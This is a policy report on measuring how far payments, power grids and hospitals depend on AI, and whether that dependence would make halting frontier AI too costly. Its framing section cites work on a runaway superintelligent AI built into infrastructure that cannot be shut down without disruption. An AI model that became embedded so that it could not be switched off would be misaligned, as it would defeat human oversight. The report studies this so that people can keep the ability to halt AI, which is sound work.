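# Measuring how far critical infrastructure depends on AI

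## What infrastructure uses AI for, and what a halt would stop

Critical infrastructure means services whose failure quickly harms many people, such as payments, electricity and hospital care. The US standards agency, NIST, gives the official American definition in its *critical infrastructure* glossary entry: systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety.

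Operators of critical infrastructure have used some forms of AI for decades. A workshop report by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes prediction and anomaly detection as long-standing uses. Generative AI, which writes text or code and can increasingly carry out tasks on request, is newer. As it spreads, regulators and researchers have begun to ask how far essential services depend on AI, meaning whether they could carry on without it. Operators need to know this to plan for outages. Governments may also need to know because some researchers want states to keep the ability to halt the most advanced AI, and a halt would be harder to order if hospitals or power grids could not run without the systems it stopped.

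### Predictive models and frontier models

A bank can use a model to score each card payment for the chance of fraud as it arrives, then hold suspicious payments or ask the customer about them. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky note in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that a model failure at a bank may cause nothing worse than a needless fraud alert. But a model that wrongly blocked payments in bulk would do more harm.

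Grid control rooms typically use AI for forecasting. Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, so operators need to know how much power people will use over the coming week. For more than 20 years, ISO New England, which runs the grid in the north-eastern United States, has used neural networks (models that learn patterns from past data) to forecast demand up to seven days ahead, according to the operator's presentation *AI in grid operations and planning* (Zheng). Its target for the average error is 1.8% from October to May and 2.6% in summer. If demand is 15,000 megawatts, a 1.8% error is 270 megawatts, which other power plants have to make up or cut back.

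A hospital's electronic health record system may include a model that uses a patient's vital signs and test results to calculate a risk score for a condition such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A nurse or doctor sees the score and decides what to do.

All three are predictive models, each trained to produce one narrow forecast or score. They are old by the standards of AI. Papalexopoulos, Hao and Peng (1994), in *An implementation of a neural network based load forecasting model*, described one for the control centre of Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility. *An adaptive modular artificial neural network hourly load forecaster* (1995) describes another that was by then in place at 20 US utilities, several of which used it in live operation.

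A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The same model can summarise a maintenance log, answer a customer, write software or, as an agent, work through a series of steps by itself. Most people know frontier models from chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many generative models are smaller or older and so are not frontier models, a distinction that matters for which systems a halt would affect.

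The two types tend to be used in different parts of an organisation. In December 2025, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, and seven partner bodies published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. The guidance sorts industrial systems into levels, from sensors and valves at the bottom to the business network at the top. Predictive models are typically used in the lower levels, close to the equipment. Large language models, the kind of generative model that handles text, are typically used in the business levels, sometimes on data exported from the levels below. The agencies add that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings.

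That describes typical practice, and operators can depart from it. PJM, another large US grid operator, mostly follows it. PJM uses an AI tool called HyperQ to check applications from new power plants for missing or deficient documents, and its chief strategy officer rules out any talk of "autonomous operation of the grid" (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*). California's grid operator, CAISO, has gone somewhat closer to live operations. It handles hundreds of requests a day to take power lines or plants out of service, and in 2025 it was testing a generative system called Genie that reads the requests, finds similar past cases and makes recommendations to staff. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that uneven results and a lack of audit trails are holding back wider use across the industry.

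### Who can switch a model off

Who can stop a model depends on whose computers it runs on. A hosted model runs on a supplier's machines. The operator sends it data, usually over the internet, and receives an answer. The supplier can switch the model off, and so can anyone with power over the supplier, such as a government or the cloud company that rents it the machines. If the operator runs the model on its own computers, the model keeps working until the operator turns it off or something breaks. A government that wanted to stop it would have to go to each operator.

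Frontier models are usually hosted, because most of their developers do not distribute copies. Predictive models often run on the operator's own computers or its software vendor's. There are many exceptions. A hospital's risk score may run in the cloud of the company that supplies its health records, and some large language models are open-weight, which means anyone can download the trained parameters and run them.

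Once an operator has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot switch it off. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, explains why running a model is much harder to control than training one. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while running the finished model can take only a few. The parameters of the leading open-weight models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett is concerned with models dangerous enough that governments would want to stop everyone from running them, but the same facts mean that a hospital with a downloaded model could keep using it after its developer had shut down every hosted service.

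Genie shows why an assessor has to ask where a system runs as well as what type it is. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, its language models run entirely in the data centres of OATI, the energy software company that built Genie. For CAISO, this is a hosted model that OATI could switch off, but a frontier developer elsewhere could not do so directly, even if its licence terms allowed it to demand a shutdown.

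CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. A utility can own such a device outright and still lose some of its functions when the vendor's service stops. The agencies advise operators to ask whether a product can work on site without constant access to the vendor's cloud, and to make sure the contract lets them turn AI features on and off themselves. They also want every AI-enabled process to be able to return to conventional automation or manual work.

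### Three kinds of halt

People who discuss halting frontier AI can have quite different measures in mind, with very different effects on anyone who already uses it.

- A training halt stops the training of more capable frontier models. Existing models keep running.
- A release halt stops developers from offering new frontier models to customers. They may go on training them, and existing models keep running.
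- A service withdrawal switches off frontier models that customers already use.

Suppose a hospital uses a predictive model to score patients for sepsis risk and a frontier model, hosted by its developer, to draft discharge letters for doctors to check. When a training halt begins, both keep working as before. They also keep working under a release halt, although the hospital will not get the better drafting model it may have been expecting. A service withdrawal stops the drafting at once, so doctors write the letters themselves or the hospital finds another model. The sepsis scoring continues because it does not use a frontier model.

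Proposals for a halt make similar distinctions. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) separates restrictions on training, on inference (running a finished model) and on post-training (further tuning after the main training run). Limits on inference could go as far as withdrawing services. Limits on post-training might leave current services alone or might also freeze updates to models that operators already use, depending on how a government wrote them.

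In the plan that Barnett describes, states would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power but allow people to keep running existing models. Some training could also continue if it were small or aimed at a narrow and safe purpose. This exception matters for infrastructure because predictive models can lose accuracy as conditions change, and operators then need to retrain them. A grid operator's demand forecaster is tiny next to a frontier model, so the threshold should leave the operator free to update it.

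A training halt could also stop services in some circumstances. Under an international agreement, each country would have to convince its rivals that its chips were running old models and not training new ones. Barnett writes that if the rivals did not trust the monitoring, states might, as a last resort, power down the chips and let inspectors confirm they were off. Every service on those chips would then stop, which would affect a hospital or a bank in much the same way as a service withdrawal.

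A service withdrawal need not cut off everyone. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for handling incidents with frontier models, describes how a developer can filter a model's outputs, limit it to narrower uses or restrict it to approved users. The most severe step is to keep the model offline until an independent review approves its return. The framework gives an external auditor as its example of an approved user. In principle a developer could also approve hospitals or grid operators, but an operator would be unwise to count on that without a contract guaranteeing access.

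### Whether dependence would make a halt too costly

If essential services come to need frontier models, governments may decide that halting them would do too much harm, even when they believe the models are dangerous. Several papers make versions of this argument. Barnett lists dependence as one way governments could lose the option of restraint, because the most visible harms of restraint grow as AI becomes part of the economy, the military and daily life. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) goes further and compares AI to power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, considers a runaway superintelligent AI built into power grids, communications and the financial system, and warns that shutting it down might disrupt civilisation.

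*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the most practical version of this problem. An organisation can have both the legal authority to stop a system and physical access to it, yet be unable to stop it without unacceptable disruption because it has no workable alternative. The paper does not treat this as inevitable. Independent fallback systems, staff who still know how to do the work and rehearsed procedures for switching over all make an interruption less disruptive.

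The key sentences in all four papers use the word "may", so it seems best to treat the argument as a hypothesis to test one service at a time. For it to hold for a particular service, three conditions must be met. The service would have to fail, or fall below an acceptable level, without the AI. The AI would have to be a frontier model that the halt could reach, which in most cases means a hosted one. And neither staff nor other software could take over before serious harm followed.

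The grid examples above don't meet these conditions. ISO New England's forecaster is a predictive model, which a halt to frontier AI would not affect. Genie was a pilot, and CAISO's staff were already processing outage requests without it. HyperQ checks paperwork. But these are a few cases that the operators or their suppliers chose to publicise, so they can't support a conclusion about infrastructure in general today, let alone in five years.

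The hypothesis is also much stronger for a service withdrawal, which would take away the models that infrastructure depends on today, than for a training halt, which would leave them running. This is partly why Barnett wants any restraint to permit continued use. A training halt would be politically difficult for other reasons. Investors have paid for data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving, and the public may want benefits that only future models would bring. Even a perfect measurement of dependence in hospitals, banks and grids would miss these pressures, so a government could find a training halt politically difficult even if every hospital could manage without AI.

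Headline adoption figures are little help in measuring how far hospitals depend on AI. The figure of 71% of US hospitals using AI, for example, comes from a 2024 survey and counts hospitals with predictive models in their health records, so it does not measure use of frontier models. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5% of hospitals in the same survey used generative AI, and gets to "half" by adding the 24.7% that only planned to adopt it within a year. The 31.5% does not separate frontier models from smaller ones, or hosted models from those that a hospital runs itself. Such counts also give the same weight to a hospital that only predicts missed appointments as to one that relies on a score to catch sepsis, and they don't show what staff at either would do if the model stopped.

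## How to tell use of AI from dependence on it

To find out whether a hospital or a bank depends on AI, an assessor has to ask what would happen if the model stopped and how long the operator could tolerate the outage. The assessor asks both questions about each critical function, a task the operator must keep performing for the service to continue, such as clearing payments or balancing the grid.

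The procedure has five steps and ends in a simple test. An operator can look up most of the answers for the first three steps. The last two need judgement, and the fifth is hard to get right without a rehearsal.

### From critical functions to restoration times

The first step is to list the critical functions. Starting with the AI tools would produce a long list of uses, many of which may have nothing to do with keeping the service running. In finance, much of the list of critical functions should already exist. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, consulted on draft sound practices for firms adopting AI. The draft points firms to existing rules on their "critical operations", which some countries call important business services.

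Next, the assessor lists the integrations in each function. An integration is one use of one AI system inside one function. A bank that uses the same model to screen payments and to answer customers' questions has two integrations, because losing the model might stop the payments but only lengthen the queue for answers. Under the FSB draft, the importance of a use of AI depends on how critical the operation is and on the AI's role in it, which can range from sorting documents to being essential. Integrations are easiest to miss in software that the operator bought for another purpose. Some large international banks read their suppliers' release notes to catch new AI features that they haven't approved.

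The third step is to name the model and its supplier. The FSB suggests that a firm's inventory of AI uses could record the underlying model, whether the firm built it, bought it or took it from an open source, and which other systems and suppliers it relies on. To judge the effect of a halt, the assessor also needs to know whose computers the model runs on and whether it is a frontier model. These entries go out of date. The FSB warns that suppliers may change the model behind a product without giving customers adequate notice. A tool that ran on a small predictive model last year may therefore run on a hosted frontier model now.

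Fourth, the assessor sets the tolerable outage, the longest time a function can be down or degraded before serious harm follows. This figure is the same whether or not the function uses AI. It's best to set it before anyone estimates recovery time, because the operator may otherwise be tempted to choose a tolerance it knows it can meet. Banks may already have a number to start from, because the FSB draft describes scenario tests that check whether critical operations can stay within an agreed tolerance for disruption. If the figure varies, the assessor should use the shortest one. For a payments system, that could be the figure for the day most employers pay wages.

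The last step is to estimate how long it would take to restore the function with a substitute and how long it would take to restore it by hand. A substitute is another model or older software that can take over the AI's task. Both times run from when the model stops until the function is back at an acceptable level. The time for a substitute includes signing a contract, connecting the substitute to the data and testing it. The time for manual work includes finding the staff, giving them access and authority, and reaching the volume the service needs.

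Under the FSB draft, firms would prepare exit strategies for their most important and riskiest uses of outside AI. These may rely on the same two routes, switching to another AI provider or continuing the service manually. EthicAI's response to the consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, objects that the draft does not address whether staff could still do the work after years of relying on AI. EthicAI is a British company that assesses how organisations manage AI, so it has a commercial interest in more checks, but the objection is a good one. A continuity plan may list manual work as the fallback even though the people who knew how to do it have left. EthicAI wants firms to keep registers of their dependencies and run periodic drills with the AI switched off.

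The final version came out on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), it names workforce deskilling as a risk and covers business continuity as part of managing outside suppliers. Its 12 practices are voluntary, so an assessor can't assume that a bank has followed any of them.

### The test

An integration is halt-sensitive if:

the halt cuts off its model, and min(S, M) > T

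- S is the time to restore the function with a substitute.
- M is the time to restore it by hand.
- T is the tolerable outage.

The shorter of the two restoration times, min(S, M), is the one that counts, because the operator needs only one route to work. If a route doesn't exist, its time is infinite. An integration passes the test if it is not halt-sensitive.

Under the formula, an operator uses an AI system without depending on it if the function stays at an acceptable level when the AI stops. The restoration time is then zero, and the integration passes. An operator that depends on the AI can also pass if, for example, the function fails when the AI stops but staff have the old software running an hour later, well within the tolerable outage.

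The two cases below show how the test works for a service withdrawal. All the numbers are invented.

| | Bank: repairing payments | Hospital: checking medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Hosted frontier model | Hosted frontier model |
| Tolerable outage (T) | 24 hours | 4 hours |
| Time to restore with a substitute (S) | 6 hours | 3 weeks |
| Time to restore by hand (M) | 48 hours | 12 hours |
| Shorter of the two | 6 hours | 12 hours |
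| Result | Passes | Fails: halt-sensitive |

The bank uses its AI model to correct payments that arrive with missing or garbled details. It has kept its older rule-based software installed and can have it working again in six hours. Bringing in enough staff to correct the payments by hand would take two days, which is too long, but the bank doesn't need them because it can use the older software.

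The hospital's model compares the medicines that new patients already take with those that its doctors prescribe, and flags dangerous combinations. The hospital has cut its night pharmacists because the model does most of the checking. It would need three weeks to install and test an open-weight model, and 12 hours to bring in enough pharmacists, both of which are too slow. Spending money on getting pharmacists in sooner would help more than spending it on a faster replacement for the model. The hospital would pass with an on-call rota that put pharmacists on the ward within three hours, but would still fail if it cut the wait for a substitute model from three weeks to one.

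Both integrations pass the test under a training halt or a release halt, because the models keep running. An assessor should therefore run the test separately for each kind of halt.

The substitute must also remain available during the halt. A bank that could switch from one developer's hosted frontier model to a rival's in a day would be protected if the first developer went bankrupt. But a government order that withdrew all frontier models would remove the rival's model too, so the bank would have to treat S as infinite unless it had another substitute. EthicAI makes a related point that when staff have redesigned their work around AI, having several vendors does not guarantee that anything could replace what the AI does.

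Testing integrations one at a time can also make an operator look safer than it is. A service withdrawal might stop ten integrations at once, and the 20 people who could cover any one of them can't cover all ten. An assessor should estimate manual restoration times assuming that everything the withdrawal affects stops together. EthicAI argues that the ability to fall back on people could erode across an industry at the same time, because firms use the same providers and redesign their work in similar ways.

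Restoration times are estimates, usually best given as ranges. If the hospital could tolerate a 4-hour outage but estimated that bringing in its pharmacists would take 3 to 12 hours, the right entry would be "unknown" until it had tried.

### What the Financial Stability Board proposes to count

An assessor in finance can start with the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), which describes what national authorities could measure. South Africa requested the report while it held the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The FSB drew on a survey of its members, interviews with authorities, published data, and meetings with financial firms, academics and AI suppliers.

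The guide divides indicators into direct and proxy. A direct indicator measures the thing of interest, and a proxy lets an authority infer something about it when direct data are missing or hard to get. For adoption, the direct indicators are:

- inventories of AI uses, broken down by financial activity, type of AI and importance to the firm;
- the share of institutions that use AI, by size of firm, type of use and type of model;
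- qualitative information from meetings with firms and from their public statements.

The proxies for adoption are AI patents, jobs that involve AI, spending on technology and research, and how often firms mention AI in documents such as annual reports.

Proxies are cheaper to collect but can mislead. The FSB reports that AI's share of patent applications by the largest US banks grew for much of a decade and then levelled off for three years. But a US Census Bureau survey showed lenders' use of AI rising sharply in 2025. The measures cover different firms, so they don't contradict each other, but someone with only the patent data might have concluded that adoption had stalled.

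The FSB also proposes indicators for weaknesses that AI could make worse. One such weakness is that firms with similar models may all buy or sell at once. No direct indicator of this exists yet, so the FSB suggests proxies such as the number of firms that use the same pre-trained model. It also cites a study of trading during ChatGPT outages, which is closer to evidence of dependence than any of the indicators because it looks at what happened when a model was unavailable.

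For cyber risk, authorities could count AI-related attacks on the financial sector and incidents at firms and their suppliers, and keep registers of the AI tools firms use for defence. For fraud and disinformation, they could track cases, campaigns and customer complaints. For the quality and control of models, the FSB suggests tracking AI's share of all the models a firm uses, trends in the faults supervisors find, and how far firms let AI systems make decisions automatically.

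That last indicator is the closest the FSB comes to measuring manual fallback, meaning a way for people to perform the function without the AI. Staff who still take part in each decision may be able to make it without the AI, but their involvement is weak evidence of this, because a clerk who approves 300 recommendations a day may have neither the time nor the skill to produce one from the raw data.

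### How the indicators fit the test

The part of the guide most relevant to dependence is a case study of reliance on outside suppliers of generative AI. The FSB organises it around four considerations.

- Criticality: a service is critical to a firm if its failure could significantly impair the firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations.
- Concentration: the degree to which many firms rely on the same few suppliers.
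- Substitutability: how easily a firm could replace the service.
- Systemic relevance: whether the failure of one supplier's critical services could affect many institutions or the wider financial system.

The guide divides 22 indicators among these and a preliminary heading on relationships with suppliers. The right-hand column below matches them to the dependence test.

| Area | Indicators proposed by the Financial Stability Board | Part of the test they inform |
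|---|---|---|
| Relationships with suppliers | Shares of AI applications that third parties implemented, that use pre-trained models, and that run off the firm's premises; firms' notices of AI relationships; firms' registers of AI suppliers; notices of incidents at those suppliers; share of all third-party business applications that rely on AI | The model and its supplier; whether a halt could cut the model off |
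| Criticality | Registers of critical AI services and suppliers; survey questions on the number of critical third-party AI applications; AI services in firms' recovery and resolution plans; AI services on banks' maps of what their critical operations rely on | The list of critical functions and the integrations in each |
| Concentration | Number of AI services, and of critical AI services, that rely on one supplier or a closely connected group; exposure to AI services in particular countries or regions; suppliers' market shares; supply-chain dependencies that firms learn of from their suppliers | How many integrations one cut-off would stop at once; whether a substitute relies on the same supplier |
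| Substitutability | Cost and performance of widely used AI services; cost of switching and time to switch; number of competing suppliers; number of firms that use vertically integrated AI systems | Time to restore with a substitute |
| Systemic relevance | Number of systemically important institutions whose critical operations rely on third-party AI; share of the sector's assets held by institutions with such reliance | How far the harm would spread if integrations failed the test |

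Only one of the 22 gives a time, and it estimates how long it takes to switch between AI services. It corresponds to S only where the substitute is another AI service, so it does not cover a return to older software.

None of the 22 indicators directly measures a manual fallback. An authority might learn something about it from a supplier incident notice if the firm recorded how its staff coped, but otherwise it would have to ask the firm. The FSB mentions that systemic relevance depends partly on how recoverable a disrupted service is, which is close to the idea of a restoration time, but its guide lists no indicator for this.

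The tolerable outage is also missing. The maps of critical operations are probably the best place to look for it, since a bank that has drawn one may also have set a tolerance for each operation. An assessor can also use the maps to see whether an AI service supports a critical function or is just used somewhere in a firm that has critical functions.

The indicators on supplier relationships are only a limited guide to what a halt to frontier AI would disrupt. Applications that run outside a firm's premises include open-weight models on rented cloud computers and fraud models hosted by software vendors, and a halt might not cut off either. The share of applications that use pre-trained models helps narrow down which ones a halt could affect, but many pre-trained models are small or open-weight. An authority could combine the two figures by counting applications that use a frontier model on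 the supplier's computers, which would be much closer to the measure needed for the test.

The FSB advises authorities to consider whether substitutes are available when they assess criticality, and adds that easily replaceable services may be less critical. That makes sense for a supervisor deciding where to direct attention, but it makes the dependence test harder. A firm may rate an AI service as non-critical either because the function doesn't matter much or because the firm believes it could replace the service quickly, and the test is supposed to check that second belief. An assessor should ask separately about the importance of the function and the ease of replacement.

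### What financial authorities collect

In early 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) surveyed its member authorities on how they monitor AI, and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collect data on adoption, most often by surveying financial firms and next most often by researching public data. Over a third of those with supervisory powers have firms report on AI as part of supervision. Just over half of the supervisors that collect data publish any aggregate findings.

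Fewer than half of the respondents collect data every year, and none do so more often. A firm could adopt a frontier AI model, build a critical function around it and let the old software lapse between two annual surveys, so annual figures are less useful for AI than for technology that changes more slowly. In 2025 the FSB judged that firms seemed to make only limited use of generative AI in critical functions, repeating a view from its 2024 report. An assessor at the end of 2026 should treat this judgement as a description of the recent past.

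Only a few financial authorities appear to focus on how critical AI services are. Some of them ask firms how many critical AI applications they have, how many of those came from outside developers, and who the main suppliers are. The FSB found little evidence that authorities study substitutability in depth. Financial authorities therefore have the least information on criticality and substitutability, the parts of the test that distinguish dependence from use.

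This is partly because collecting data costs firms and authorities money, and because AI suppliers often fall outside financial regulators' powers. Some authorities also told the FSB that they prefer rules that apply to all technologies alike, and plan to rely on their existing rules for outside suppliers and model risk. That is reasonable in one respect, because if a bank has rehearsed the loss of every critical supplier, it may not matter much which of them sell AI. But a rehearsal that removes only one supplier lets the bank turn to a competitor, and a service withdrawal could remove the competitor as well.

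Several respondents suggested cutting authorities' surveys down to a few high-value questions, but the FSB thinks surveys alone may be unable to establish criticality. One way to reconcile these views would be to keep the general survey short and ask for the tolerable outage and both restoration times only where an integration supports a critical function. Those integrations should be a small part of most firms' inventories. Supervisors could then check a few of the answers in person.

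### Errors in surveys of AI use

Surveys are still the main source of numbers, but one problem with them is that authorities define AI differently. Some use the OECD's definition or the one in the EU's AI Act, others have written their own, and a few have none. A bank whose only AI is a 15-year-old fraud model counts as a user under a broad definition but not in a survey of generative AI. As a result, adoption can appear to differ between countries with similar banks, or to jump in the year a survey changes its wording. Comparing figures only for the same type of model avoids this error.

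Voluntary surveys have a different problem, which is that the firms that answer may not be typical. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 of 1,000 firms use AI. If 60% of the users reply but only 20% of the others do, the survey gets 180 replies from users and 140 from non-users, and reports that 56% of firms use AI when the true figure is 30%. One authority told the FSB that it got a very high response rate to a voluntary survey by asking simple questions and making the form easy for firms with little to report. This suggests such firms tend to drop out of longer surveys, which would inflate the measured adoption rate. Voluntary surveys can also understate adoption, since firms whose business model relies on AI may not want to disclose how they use it.

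Survey results may be unreliable if few firms respond, or if the results change a lot when the authority separates large firms from small ones. Even a representative sample can mislead if it counts every firm equally, because a few large banks may handle most of a country's payments. The FSB notes that including many small firms can obscure how much the large ones use AI, and that the Census Bureau's survey covers the largest institutions unevenly.

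Where authorities measure criticality at all, they tend to rely on firms' own ratings. UK firms, for example, rated only about 16% of the AI uses implemented by third parties as highly material. That may be accurate, but EthicAI points out that a firm can reduce the oversight an AI system needs by putting it in a lower category. Firms may also not know how critical a tool is if they have never run the function without it. An assessor should be suspicious when similar firms give the same tool very different ratings, or when a firm can't support its rating with a drill result or a figure for how long an outage it could tolerate. The assessor can also quickly check the rating against the firm's own map of critical operations. If the map shows a payment system relying on a tool that the firm rated as minor in the survey, either the map or the rating is wrong.

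The last error concerns models that a firm gets from a supplier and then modifies. The FSB found that some firms report these as third-party models and others as internally developed. Suppose a hypothetical bank has ten AI applications: three it built, four it bought and left unchanged, and three it bought and modified. Its third-party share is 70% if the modified models count as third-party and 40% if they count as internal. A survey that mixes both practices will understate how much firms rely on suppliers, and its figure may change from year to year because firms have changed how they report these models.

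Neither label shows whether a halt would cut the model off. A bank may report a modified frontier model as its own even though it still runs on the developer's computers. An assessor who finds an "internally developed" language model should therefore ask to see where it runs and whether the bank pays a developer for each use.

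## Measuring AI in banking, insurance and markets

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have surveyed UK financial firms about AI four times since 2019. The surveys ask who supplied each AI system and how important the firm thinks it is, so they are more useful for judging dependence than a count of users. The Bank of England published the fourth report, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, on 26 October 2026.

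### The 2026 UK survey

DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) found that 86% of the 196 firms that replied use AI. Generative AI accounts for 56% of the systems they reported. Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) reports that firms rated about 7% of their systems as highly material, meaning they matter a lot to the business. Third parties supplied just over half of those.

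| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that replied | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Share of AI systems from third parties | 33% | 39% |
| Share of AI systems that firms rated highly material | 16% | 7% |
| Third parties' share of highly material systems | 35% | 53% |
| Share of AI systems in operations and IT | 22% | 31% |

The number of highly material systems rose even though their share of all reported systems fell from 16% to 7%. The total must therefore have more than doubled, so firms probably added some important systems and many more minor ones. The share falls whenever a bank gives its staff another drafting tool, even if its payment operations stay the same, so a lower share doesn't necessarily mean that AI has become less important to finance. The number of highly material systems per firm would be a better guide to dependence.

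The 53% figure also requires careful interpretation. Third parties now supply at least one and a half times as many highly material systems as in 2024, because both the total and their share of it rose. Some of that increase comes from the sample, which grew by two-thirds. The regulators caution that changes in the respondents and in the survey's scope limit direct comparisons between years.

Ten firms reported 43% of all the systems, while almost half of respondents reported ten systems or fewer each. The 56% figure for generative AI therefore depends heavily on what a few firms do, and perhaps on how they count. One bank may record a coding assistant as a single system, and another may record it once for each team that uses it. If those ten firms also handle most of the country's payments, it makes sense for them to dominate the total, but outsiders can't tell from aggregated results whether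 they do.

The survey was voluntary and stayed open until 31 July, according to *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), a client notice from the law firm Burges Salmon. Only 105 firms completed the full version, which included the detailed questions on agents. Of these firms, 80% have deployed agents, but that share is probably too high for the industry as a whole because firms with little to report tend to drop out of longer surveys.

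Most of those agents have limited freedom. DIGIT reports that 80% of the 105 firms use agents to support people's decisions, 46% have agents that act within set rules, and 22% have agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, have agents that start and finish tasks with little human involvement. These are percentages of firms, so they don't show how much work the agents do.

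Firms know much less about the AI they buy than about the AI they build. Wraight reports that 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of their third-party systems, compared with 77% for internal ones, and that 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. This makes it harder to judge what a halt in AI services would do. An insurer may know who supplies its claims software but not that the supplier sends every claim to a frontier model. A regulator may therefore have to ask suppliers which systems would stop if a service were withdrawn.

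### The 2024 survey as a baseline

The 118 respondents to the previous survey included 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) defines AI very broadly, as the simulation of human intelligence by machines, including systems that learn, make decisions or solve problems.

Most of the AI that firms described in 2024 was probably predictive. The most common technique, at 32% of uses, was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees into a single prediction. Foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks, made up 17%. All frontier models are foundation models, so frontier AI made up at most 17% of uses that year.

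Even that figure is uncertain. Firms classified only 10% of their uses as transformers, the design behind large language models, although most foundation models are transformers. They may have put some bought-in models into a separate category for third-party or proprietary models, perhaps because they didn't know which design those models used.

The regulators' categories also make it hard to measure growth, because the 17% for 2024 refers to foundation models and the 56% for 2026 refers to generative AI. But generative systems almost always run on foundation models, so generative AI's share in 2024 was probably no higher than 17%. The increase looks too large for the change of wording to explain, though some of it may come from the change in respondents.

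The 2024 report gives separate materiality ratings for foundation models, which the 2026 headlines do not. Firms rated 12% of their foundation model uses as highly material, compared with 16% of all AI uses. Foundation models made up 17% of all AI uses, so about 2% of all AI uses were both highly material and based on foundation models. A quarter of these were in operations and IT, the largest group, and 18% were in retail banking.

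If firms still give generative systems the top rating three-quarters as often as AI in general, highly material generative systems make up roughly 3% of the total in 2026. Some of these will be open-weight or older models that a halt to frontier AI would not affect. An assessor at a typical bank might therefore have only a few systems to examine, but materiality ratings are not a reliable way to identify them.

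This is because the regulators asked firms to rate materiality, which they defined by the size of a use, such as the money or number of customers involved, and its importance to business decisions, with attention to the firm's solvency and financial performance. The definition did not mention how soon harm would follow if the model stopped. A model that helps a bank value its loan book could affect its solvency, yet the bank might manage for weeks without it. A tool that fills in missing payment details may look minor, but payments could start to pile up on the first afternoon without it.

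The survey's figures on suppliers also have limits. Third-party systems rose from 17% of uses in 2022 to 33% in 2024. The regulators also asked each firm to name its top three providers of cloud services, models and data. The three leading model providers accounted for 44% of all the names firms gave, up from 18% two years earlier. That is a large change, but the share is based on mentions, so a bank that runs one minor tool on a provider's model adds as much to it as a bank that runs a hundred.

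Firms reported that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making and that 2% were fully autonomous. That 2% is a share of uses, most of them probably predictive, whereas the 2026 figure of 2% for broadly autonomous agents is a share of firms. The two shares could move in opposite directions, so the matching figures don't show that nothing has changed.

Adoption was lowest, at 57%, in the group that included payment companies, exchanges and other market infrastructure. That figure may come from only a few companies, because this group, the non-bank lenders and the investment firms together made up only 31 of the 118 respondents. It may therefore offer little reassurance about infrastructure that many other firms rely on.

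### Evidence from outside the UK

Few other financial authorities measure how critical AI is, as the FSB found in 2025. The FSB's later work is qualitative. In its June 2026 draft on sound practices, it concludes from authorities' surveys and their talks with industry that AI use is relatively advanced at internationally active banks, large trading firms and asset managers, and payment providers. Adoption appears to have sped up since 2024, at different rates in different countries. The draft also refers to what authorities in Singapore, Hong Kong, Japan, Switzerland and Canada have published on responsible AI use. Such guidance can improve how a bank manages AI, but it doesn't measure whether the bank could operate without AI.

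The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed more of the world for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which opens by describing AI as becoming "a central, structural component" of global finance. The UK results support the view that AI is widespread. Whether it is structural, meaning that the system would fail without it, depends on what the models do in each function.

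### What the models do in each function

In payments, AI seems mostly to check customers and transactions, while conventional software moves the money. According to the FSB draft, payment firms use AI particularly to analyse customers' behaviour for signs of risk and to verify new customers' identities. Operators of market infrastructure, such as clearing and settlement systems, are exploring AI that spots unusual transactions, and some are considering it for settlement itself. Few UK firms let AI agents start payments. DIGIT reports that no more than 9% of firms in the full survey used agents for sensitive activities such as this or planned to in the coming year.

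Losing an AI check can also stop a service. If a bank refuses to release payments that have no fraud score, losing the scoring model stops the payments. The same model would be much less critical at a bank that lets small payments through unscored for a few hours and accepts some extra fraud.

Card fraud models are usually predictive, and they often approve or decline a payment without human review because the customer is waiting at the till. Money-laundering checks leave more time, so a model typically flags a pattern of transactions and an investigator decides whether to report it. In 2024 third parties supplied 64% of AI uses in risk and compliance, which probably includes many of these checks. A halt to frontier AI would affect these third-party products only if the vendor had built a frontier model into them.

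Credit scoring also relies mainly on predictive models, such as decision trees and neural networks. Lenders may build or buy these models and run them on their own computers or in the cloud. A lender can use the score to approve simple applications automatically or show it to an underwriter, who makes the decision. The FSB draft describes banks as more cautious about using AI for core financial decisions than for operations, partly because they may be unable to explain the results. It also notes that smaller institutions in some countries work with AI providers to develop credit scoring tools. Such a lender may have few underwriters and no older scorecard to return to, so it could depend more on AI than a large bank with many more AI systems.

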